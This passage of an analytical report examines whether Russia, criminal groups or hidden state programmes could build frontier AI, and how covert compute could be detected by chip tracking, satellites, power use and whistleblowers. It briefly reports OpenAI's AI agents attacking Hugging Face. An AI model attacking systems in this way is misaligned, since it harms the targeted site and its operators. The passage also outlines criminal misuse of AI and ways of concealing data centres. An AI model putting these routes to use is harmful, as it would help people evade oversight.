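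### How good are GigaChat and Yandex's models?

Sber released GigaChat 4 in November 2026 and lets anyone download it. It is the largest Russian language model, and experts put its cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $80 million), according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports Sber's comparison with five rivals, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4, in which GigaChat 4 came first in Russian conversation and was among the leaders overall. Sber left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese open-weight model, and every American model.

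Outsiders have been less impressed by earlier versions. Dubow (2025) noted that GigaChat reached 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than a year after American models did. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that GigaChat's open-weight models scored well below Chinese and American ones. He doubted the closed versions' scores because one programming result jumped from 38% to about 87%. Even on a Russian industry leaderboard, the March 2026 version is in 22nd place, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026). Any Russian or Japanese model that Artificial Analysis had tested by October was behind Mistral's Large 4.

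By its developers' own figures, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the version before GigaChat 4, averaged 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. On a test of practical work through a computer's command line, it scored 13 against DeepSeek's 29. The Russian model was available by August 2026, so by these tests it was up to eight months behind on average, and further behind on long practical tasks.

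Sber's head, German Gref, gives similar numbers. In June he said that Russia was six to eight months behind China, which was itself about half a year behind the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). In September he put the gap with China at about six months and expected it to persist, as Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* reports. Together, his figures put Russia 12 to 14 months behind the United States. The true lag on difficult work is probably longer, because Gref has a product to sell and developers' own choice of tests can make a model look better than it is, as it did with DeepSeek's.

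Russian models have one clear strength, their knowledge of Russia. In early 2026 they took the first six places on SLAVA, a test of 14,000 questions on the subject, in a study reported by Inc. Russia. The researchers, from ITMO University in St Petersburg, caution that the test mainly measures local knowledge and shows little about programming, mathematics or science.

Yandex, the country's largest internet company, has relied more on foreign work. Rambler's *Как устроены российские конкуренты ChatGPT* reports that it built an earlier YandexGPT on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though its engineers changed most of the original weights. In July 2026 Gref claimed that Yandex merely retrained Chinese models, which Yandex denied. Two months later Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) reports that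 the model has 80 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. At about six operations per active weight per token, training would have taken roughly 0.3 trillion trillion operations, about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

### Chips, sanctions and emigration

The United States and its allies stopped selling advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia's best-known AI supercomputers were built before then. iFeng's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists three at Yandex and two at Sber, which mostly use Nvidia's A100 and the older V100. Yandex's three machines have about 3,800 A100s in total. If each chip sustained 125 trillion operations a second, the machines could together train R1 in about three months, but GPT-5 would take more than four years. Russia cannot make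 replacements, because its factories can mass-produce only chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026). Leading manufacturers reached those sizes between about 1999 and 2004.

Russia still has access to newer chips despite the ban. Sber reported on the MERA leaderboard that it ran GigaChat 3.1 on 32 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after the ban, so someone must have brought these chips in through another country or rented them abroad. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 servers for advanced AI chips to Russia in five months. With eight chips each, the servers would hold almost 8,900 chips, which could train GPT-5 in about seven months if they were all H100s in one place. Russia's compute may therefore be several times that of its official supercomputers, but it is still far below that of xAI's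 data centre, which has 100,000 chips.

Buying chips this way is expensive and risky. Kommersant notes that without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown could mean replacing the whole machine. Gref blames the lag behind China mainly on the shortage of compute, and participants at a September security conference expected the gap to widen for the same reason, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*. Funding is also short. According to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*, a Yandex manager said that Western models receive 20 to 30 times as much investment as his company's Alice AI.

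Russia has also lost many of the people who could build such models. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, left in 2022, although most still worked for Russian employers. Yandex split in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a team of about 1,300 people abroad. That team's company, Nebius, now rents AI compute to Microsoft. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), which used to train students for the world's leading technology companies, is losing researchers and foreign partners, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia’s leading technical universities internationally* (2026). The institute's ties to the defence industry have isolated it from other countries, although they have also made it indispensable to Russia.

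### AI in the war in Ukraine

Both sides in the war jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres before impact. The simplest use of AI lets the drone keep steering towards its target without the link. The pilot chooses a target and marks it on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's computer stores what the target looks like. The computer then finds the closest match in each new video frame and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre.

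More advanced drones can also recognise targets. Engineers train a small neural network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can outline a possible tank or lorry and estimate how likely the identification is to be right. If the drone can also compare the ground below with stored images, it can navigate without satellites, search an area and attack without a pilot.

Russia has used all of these methods to some degree. ZALA, a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov, has added automatic target tracking to its Lancet attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a newer Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets by itself. The V2U's computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module about the size of a bank card, sold for use in robots. Ukrainian specialists found the same type of module in a version of the long-range Shahed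 drone. Ukraine has a motive to publicize foreign parts in Russian weapons, but it had the wreckage to examine. The parts indicate how much computing power a drone has, but not how often it attacks without a pilot.

Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022, and it has a research campus called ERA on the Black Sea. In 2024 it created Rubicon, a centre that tests drones and tactics, trains crews and hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. Rubicon owes part of its success to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not work on them, and they need no AI. The armed forces added a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2025.

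### Why better drones are not progress toward AGI

A recognition network on a drone typically has a few million to a few tens of millions of weights, while GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion. One engineer with a good graphics card can train such a network in days. It can tell a tank from a tractor, but it cannot read an order, plan a supply route or learn a new job. All the definitions of AGI in use require a broader range of abilities than these networks are built to have.

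The drones improve quickly because crews send back video from thousands of flights, engineers label it and retrain the network, and the next batch goes to the front within weeks. This process depends on a war, cameras and cheap modules. The experience gives Russia almost no help in building a general model, which requires huge amounts of varied text and tens of thousands of chips running together for months.

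Ukraine has built similar drones, in some cases earlier than Russia, and nobody infers that it has a secret AGI programme. Progress that a country would make with or without such a programme is not evidence that it has one.

General models could still be useful in war, for example for summarising intelligence or writing software for drones. An army can use a downloaded model for these tasks, so such use would not show that Russia was training a frontier model either.

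### Could Russia be hiding a frontier programme?

Russia has a long tradition of secret science. The Soviet Union designed its first atomic bomb in Sarov, a closed city left off maps, and ran a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning them. Scientists in Sarov still design nuclear warheads. In June 2025 the prime minister held a meeting there on supercomputing and AI, according to Rambler. Ukraina.ru describes a separate state system for AI in the defence industry and other sensitive sectors, physically cut off from outside networks and supervised by the security services.

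The most suspicious publicly known case is at Moscow State University, where Katerina Tikhonova, reportedly Putin's daughter, runs a closed AI centre with a supercomputer called MGU-270. Even staff of the university's own computing centre cannot get in, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Daughter Takes Control of Closed AI Hub at Moscow State University* (2026), which cites the independent outlet T-Invariant. But MGU-270 is small, and the speed the university announced when launching it in 2023 is the same as that of the modest computing centre in Wuhan, far too slow to train a frontier model. A simpler reason for keeping people out is that the machine contains Nvidia chips that reached Russia through Chinese companies under an invented brand name, and visitors might reveal how.

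Russia has to smuggle in its best AI chips, whereas the Soviet Union could mine uranium and build its own reactors. Sber and Yandex's complaints about chip shortages do not rule out a secret frontier model, because the companies would also be short if the state were taking the chips for itself. The total supply is stronger evidence against a secret frontier model, because even a laboratory with every chip in the 2024 shipments could only produce a model of GPT-5's size, which is no longer near the frontier. To do better, it would need a training method that uses much less compute, and would have to find it with fewer specialists than Russia had in 2021. A secret Russian frontier model is therefore very unlikely, but a secret model at the level of 2025, or a smaller one for code-breaking or intelligence analysis, is quite possible.

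### Cheaper routes

Russian companies already use Chinese open-weight models heavily. Customers of MTS, a large cloud provider, generated 11 times as much text with Chinese models in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On Yandex's platform, Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for more than a third of use. The army could also run Chinese models on a closed network, though Ukraina.ru reports that the defence industry may not use Western open models such as Llama without thoroughly auditing and rewriting their code. For most purposes, this would give Russia a better model than it could train in secret, and it would only have to pay for the chips to run it.

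Espionage could also help Russia, as it helped the Soviet Union build the bomb. Russian intelligence still breaks into technology companies. In 2024 Microsoft reported that Russian state hackers had read its executives' emails and reached some of its source code. There is no public evidence that Russia has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. An unreleased model would be the most valuable target, but Russia would still need chips to run it. The stolen copy would also soon be outdated unless spies could steal newer versions.

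A partnership with China could bring Russia chips and expertise, but the evidence for a deep one is weak. Moscow State University has announced two joint laboratories with its partner university in Shenzhen, one of them for AI algorithms, and Chinese companies have acted as middlemen for Nvidia chips. But China is itself short of advanced chips, and its large companies risk American sanctions if they supply Russia openly. Relying on China would also give Beijing some of the power over Russia that Putin fears. Beijing could stop supplying chips and newer models, although it could not disable a model that Russians had already downloaded.

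## Criminal organisations: users and thieves of AI, with no sign of builders

Organised crime is on the list of racers because criminal groups develop their own AGIs in one of Glenn's scenarios. Nobody has publicly identified a group trying to do this. Police forces and AI companies have documented criminals using other people's models for fraud and extortion, stealing access to them and, in one case, trying hard to get access to a model before its release. The richest thieves could pay for a training run, but they would also need chips, researchers and a safe building, and they can get a strong model much more cheaply.

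### What a frontier model costs and what crime earns

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected training runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

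The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs for its released models. A developer following others' work could skip many of the experiments.

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, puts their 2025 takings at about $820 million (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). The total may pass $900 million as analysts identify more payments (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*). Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 120 ransomware brands in 2025 (*The evolving threat landscape*, 2026), so the average brand took at most about $7 million.

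Outright theft brings in more. Thieves stole over $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about $2 billion of which went to North Korea (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). The largest theft took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day.

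| Criminal income | Amount | How long it would cover Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Average ransomware brand, 2025 | $7 million | An hour and a half |
| All ransomware payments, 2025 | $820 million | 7 or 8 days |
| Bybit theft | $1.5 billion | 14 days |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, 2025 | $2 billion | 18 days |
| All cryptocurrency thefts, 2025 | $3.4 billion | 31 days |
| Scams in East and Southeast Asia, 2023 (UN estimate of losses) | $18 billion to $37 billion | 5 to 11 months |

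The comparison overstates the cost of building a model, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. The Bybit money would have covered a single final training run, which costs a few hundred million dollars. The scam industry as a whole earns enough to fund a serious laboratory, but hundreds of separate operations share that money. Drug cartels probably also earn billions, but they have many other people to pay.

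Larger figures for criminal money can mislead. Wallets linked to illicit activity received at least $154 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026), but that figure counts transfers, including those states made to evade sanctions. Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), but they were mostly handling other people's money for a fee.

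### What money does not buy

Estimates of training costs usually count only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up, which makes sense for a company that will use the chips again. A gang buying the chips would have to pay the full price, which is $3 billion for 100,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each, before the building and electricity. It could rent them instead, but very few companies rent out clusters of that size, and they would want to know who the customer was.

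Researchers are nearly as large an expense as chips. Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models. AI researchers can earn fortunes legally, and a gang would need many of them for months or years. Any one of them might go to the police. Some scam operations force trafficked people to work for them, but forcing someone to follow a script is much easier than forcing them to solve research problems.

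A training site is also hard to move or hide. Gangs survive by spreading rented servers across several countries and abandoning them when necessary. When they gather equipment in one place, police can seize it. Europol describes a Latvian group that ran 40,000 SIM cards on 1,200 devices and rented the phone numbers to fraudsters until police arrested the group in October 2025. A frontier data centre would be much harder to hide than those devices.

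Criminals in Southeast Asia have kept large scam compounds for years where officials tolerate them. A corrupt government's protection might also let a gang keep a site for building AI, but the gang would still lack the chips and the researchers.

### What criminals do with AI

Fraud is the best-documented criminal use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its messages mention individuals losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate messages between staff and record workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people using ChatGPT may themselves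 have been victims.

A larger case involved a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and calm suspicions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand.

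Criminals also use AI to break into organisations and extort them. In one 2025 campaign, criminals used Anthropic's coding tool against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes another criminal who had only basic coding skills but sold ransomware that AI had written.

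In 2026, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another of the group's attacks, the intruders reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had code to exploit a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it widely. Google may have stopped them in time. It has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code, but it inferred this from the code's style, which included an invented severity score. Google does not know which model the criminals used.

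These reports differ on how much AI has changed crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people it banned had mostly added AI to their existing methods. In April 2026 Europol still described AI that plans and acts by itself as a developing driver of crime. Anthropic, whose newest cases are from August, found that AI carried out or directed most of the hacking operations it described. The later date explains some of the difference, but Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it banned only 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026.

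Ransomware gangs claimed about 50% more attacks in 2025, but total payments fell by about 8% because the share of victims who paid dropped from 63% to 29%. Nobody has worked out how much of the rise in attacks was due to AI.

### Getting a strong model without building one

The simplest way for a criminal group to get an AI model is to download one. Europol describes the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software, as a hub for language models that criminals have built or adapted to remove the usual restrictions. The adapted models start from someone else's work, and Europol gives no example of a group training a frontier model of its own.

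In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was defending itself against an attack by AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards on a leading American model hindered the defenders, so they switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An attacker could make the same switch, and no company would have a record of what he asked the model to do. Reports by AI companies therefore probably miss much of what the more careful criminals do.

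The best open model a criminal can download is about three to six months behind the best public models, and further behind on hard hacking tasks. One setup for Kimi K3 requires 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million at $30,000 each. That is less than a third of what an average ransomware brand takes in a year. Smaller models need far fewer chips.

Criminals can avoid even this delay by misusing a commercial service. Anthropic describes thieves who steal customers' login details and brokers who sell them. The buyer gets computing time at the victim's expense, and his activity appears under the victim's name. Google has also found criminals and state hackers using automated sign-ups to get cheap or anonymous access to advanced models. One group cheated its buyers by advertising cheap access to Claude, secretly giving them a different model and stealing their Claude accounts.

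Criminals who misuse an AI service face its safeguards, which are strictest on the strongest models. Anthropic found no criminals using its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for hacking or fraud, although it can only count the misuse it notices. The criminals in its cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

Publicly available AI services also lag behind the companies' unreleased models by weeks or months. This supports the British official's view that criminals are unlikely to exploit the encryption weaknesses those models found.

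At least two groups have tried to get around that gap. In April 2026, a few people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to the restricted Mythos preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They could use the model, but there is no indication that they had its weights or belonged to organised crime.

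The second group was clearly criminal. It was Russian-speaking, had previously broken into hotel booking and payment systems, and had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million from one theft. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group's stated goal was to use a Claude model before its release, and that it tried more than a dozen ways of getting in, all of which failed. The group did steal working login details for several AI services from a company that supplies the industry. These attacks are the best evidence that criminals want frontier models before release.

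### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights would give criminals a permanent copy without the company's safeguards on access. If the model had not been released, they could be ahead of the public for a while. They might prefer to sell the copy to a state or threaten to publish it, since ShinyHunters already makes money that way with stolen data.

No public evidence shows that a criminal group has stolen a frontier model's weights. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen the most capable hacking groups, which usually work for states, attack frontier models directly. It had often seen private firms attempt distillation. But a successful theft might go unnoticed, and a company that discovered one might keep quiet.

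Theft is possible. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at the third of the study's five security levels should be able to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most leading laboratories are only now reaching that level. If he is right, a skilled criminal group might until recently have had a reasonable chance of stealing weights.

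The best-known leak happened without hacking in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. The more organisations have a copy of a model's weights, the more people could leak them, but outside users of Mythos mostly get access over the internet and never hold the weights.

### Smuggling chips for other people

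Smugglers have moved more AI chips than a criminal laboratory would need, but they sell the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, more than xAI had in its first large data centre. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments.

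In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that one such network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the paperwork misidentified the goods. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

Most known smugglers of this kind are traders with shell companies and look little like a mafia. Chinese buyers pay them well above the normal price, so they serve China's effort whether or not any official asks them to. The trade in stolen AI access works similarly. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distillation by Alibaba. It says Chinese laboratories generally reach Claude through intermediaries who use false identities and stolen cards. Criminals who supply chips or access this way can affect the race between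 states and companies without developing AI themselves.

### North Korea, where the state is the thief

North Korea is the hardest case to classify, because its hackers rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges on the government's behalf. In 2024 a UN panel of experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The panel reported that such thefts help pay for the country's nuclear weapons and missiles. If Garcia's figure is right, the hackers took about $2 billion in 2025 alone.

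North Koreans also use AI to earn and steal money. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a scheme in which they used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Google found a North Korean group called APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

If any thief built a frontier model, it would most likely be North Korea. It steals $2 billion a year in cryptocurrency, and it has skilled programmers it can order to work on a project and sites that no foreign police force can raid. But the money would not cover 100,000 chips, and the government also wants to spend it on missiles. Sanctions prevent it from buying chips legally, and the country is short of electricity. There is no public evidence that it is training a frontier model, and any such project would be a state programme funded by crime.

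Elsewhere, states and criminals more often trade with each other as customers and suppliers. Corder (2025) reports Europol's warning that organised crime was becoming entangled with state-sponsored attempts to destabilise Europe. In 2026 Europol added that states use criminal networks for disruptive attacks and buy the same services that criminals do. A state with a strong secret model could lend it to a criminal network, and investigators might then mistake the state's ability for the network's own.

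### What would change the picture

Signs that criminals were building models would include a gang running a large group of chips for months on something other than cryptocurrency mining, and credible reports of a gang recruiting researchers who know how to train large models. Another large theft or a more convincing scam would be much weaker evidence, since existing models are enough for both.

A criminal attack beyond the capability of any public or open-weight model would more likely be evidence of stolen weights or a state's help than of a gang's own laboratory. Investigators could look for signs of theft, such as a ransom demand over model weights or a stolen model on sale with proof that it was genuine.

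Criminals would probably not start building their own models just because training became cheaper, since a gang that could afford to train last year's frontier model could still download a better one for free. They would have more reason to build if companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models and made their services much harder to misuse. Even then, they would still have the models they had already downloaded, which would be good enough for most frauds.

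## How a hidden AGI programme could be detected

A state that trained a frontier model in secret would need chips, electricity, buildings, money and people, and any of these could expose the programme. Several researchers have studied which signs are hardest to hide, because a treaty to limit AI would work only if countries could catch each other cheating. No such treaty exists, so inspectors cannot enter a suspected site or attach a meter to its power supply. For now, outsiders have to rely on trade records, satellites, spies and leaks.

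### Following the chips

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. A state that wanted 100,000 of the best chips would have to get them, directly or through middlemen, from these few suppliers.

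Sales records can therefore show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in Chinese hands, and the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these owners, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

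That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden programme. Analysts often measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If one state held all the missing chips and each was as fast as an H100, it would have less computing power than Colossus 2. But a tenth of the missing chips would match the data centre xAI opened in 2024.

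A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold just 15% of the world's frontier chips, partly because the group looks only for large sites. Smuggled chips, such as the roughly 140,000 that may have reached China in 2024, are even harder to track.

### What satellites can see

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track one site in Inner Mongolia. Builders were clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and coloured smears in the images showed that its cooling fans were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the cooling towers in March 2026 and cars outside a second building in May. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 170 megawatts of computing hardware,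 with the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, based on the cooling equipment, company statements and the likely type of chip.

Huawei held a ceremony when work on this site began, and the local government announced when one of the buildings passed an official check. A secret site would have no such announcements, so analysts would have to recognise it from its appearance alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that tries to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for very roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of US buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use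 the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

These results apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. A state could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. They also warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

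Some people have suggested hiding data centres from satellites by building them under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites would be detectable, and it is unclear whether they could be large enough to train a frontier model. The state might also have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025), which would increase the number of people who know about the site.

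### How much electricity it would use

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip uses up to 0.7 kilowatts, and most of the rest goes to other parts of the server. Cooling and other losses typically add another 20% to 40%, for a total of 156 to 182 megawatts.

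Scher and Thiergart equate 6 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 H100s, with the consumption of 5,500 American homes. The servers at a 5,000-chip site therefore use as much power as a small town, and those at a 100,000-chip site use as much as a city with about 120,000 homes. The reactors on some American aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a navy could run the larger site with one or two of them, without drawing on the public grid.

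Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. That is eight times what 100,000 H100s need, and more than the 800 megawatts that San Diego uses on average. With cooling, the site could draw about 1,240 megawatts, which would take six to twelve naval reactors of 100 to 200 megawatts each. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the hardware could well need anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Even at the lower figure, the site would be too large to pass for an ordinary commercial building such as a supermarket.

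Better chips make the same amount of computing easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the figure at 1.4. Better algorithms also make a programme easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how quickly a 130-megawatt programme would shrink if these trends continued and the state always had the newest chips.

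| Years later | Chips improve 1.4 times a year | Chips improve 1.6 times a year | Chips improve 1.6 times and algorithms 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 93 MW | 81 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 66 MW | 51 MW | 6 MW |
| 4 | 34 MW | 20 MW | 0.2 MW |

Better chips alone would bring the programme below the 10-megawatt limit in five and a half years at the faster rate, or seven and a half at the slower one. If algorithms improved as well, it would take less than two years.

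Existing sites differ widely in how much power they need for the same amount of computing. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of computing hardware, or 0.63 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, half of what an actual H100 needs. The Huawei site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A secret Chinese programme using these less efficient chips would therefore need more than three times as much power as an American one with the same computing power, which would make it easier to detect.

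The shrinking helps a state reproduce last year's model in secret but not keep up with the frontier, because the companies use their more efficient chips to train bigger models. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* adds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. Sites with a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, so watchers would have plenty of time to notice one.

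A state could instead spread its chips over many small sites and connect them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and they expect training across such sites to become practical. Even if it cost 30% more, a determined state could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked. This is the main reason they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings.

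### Money, staff and leaks

Splitting a programme across several sites makes the buildings harder to find, but the state still has to buy the hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the cost of breaking a proposed treaty by training a model this way. A model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, would cost about $441 million, and one that took 100 trillion trillion operations would cost several billion. The study therefore rates financial and procurement intelligence as very well suited to finding such a programme. A government can hide this spending in a classified budget, but most governments would have to buy the chips from foreign companies and could not control those companies' records. The study also argues that inspecting one site could expose the others.

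Baker and colleagues counted the people named in the technical papers on three models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These totals probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret team could be smaller if it copied published methods, but it would still need technicians, suppliers and guards as well as researchers.

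If a secret programme recruited many top AI researchers, their colleagues might notice. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. If 85 of the best left their jobs without saying where they were going, other laboratories would probably hear about it. Missing publications are a weaker sign now than they were when Flyorov noticed the gap in American physics journals, because AI companies keep much of their own research secret, and a researcher who stops publishing has usually just taken a job at one of them.

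Scher lists whistleblowers first among methods for finding covert projects. He suggests rewarding them and giving their families asylum. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues for relying on people, since even a project divided into sealed compartments would involve many staff who could talk.

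Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowers, interviews and spying would work, because a state could choose a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. They and Scher also point out that AI may take over much of the research, leaving fewer people who could reveal the programme. Data centres would still need builders and electricians, but they may not know what the chips are for.

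### Which signs researchers trust most

| Source | Stronger signs | Weaker signs |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Chip production and sales | Buildings and power use, if the programme is spread over small sites |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Records that follow each chip from the factory, and several kinds of human evidence together | Satellite images and public information |
| Scher, 2026 | Whistleblowers, then spying on likely participants | Lie detectors and sting operations |
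| Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 | Satellite images of sites above 10 megawatts, and chip sales | All physical signs of smaller or disguised sites |

The disagreement about satellites is smaller than it looks. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they are considering a state determined to hide its programme, which could evade satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit on sites that nobody was trying to hide, and they are much more cautious when they consider concealment.

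Tracking chips would work best under a treaty that required manufacturers and owners to report every chip. Without one, Epoch AI and others have to infer who owns the chips from company reports, and an intelligence agency has to spy on the suppliers. A state that already has unreported chips can use them without appearing in new sales records. The best evidence of a very large programme would therefore probably come from chip purchases and satellites together, while detecting a small one would depend on someone revealing it.

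### What it means to see nothing

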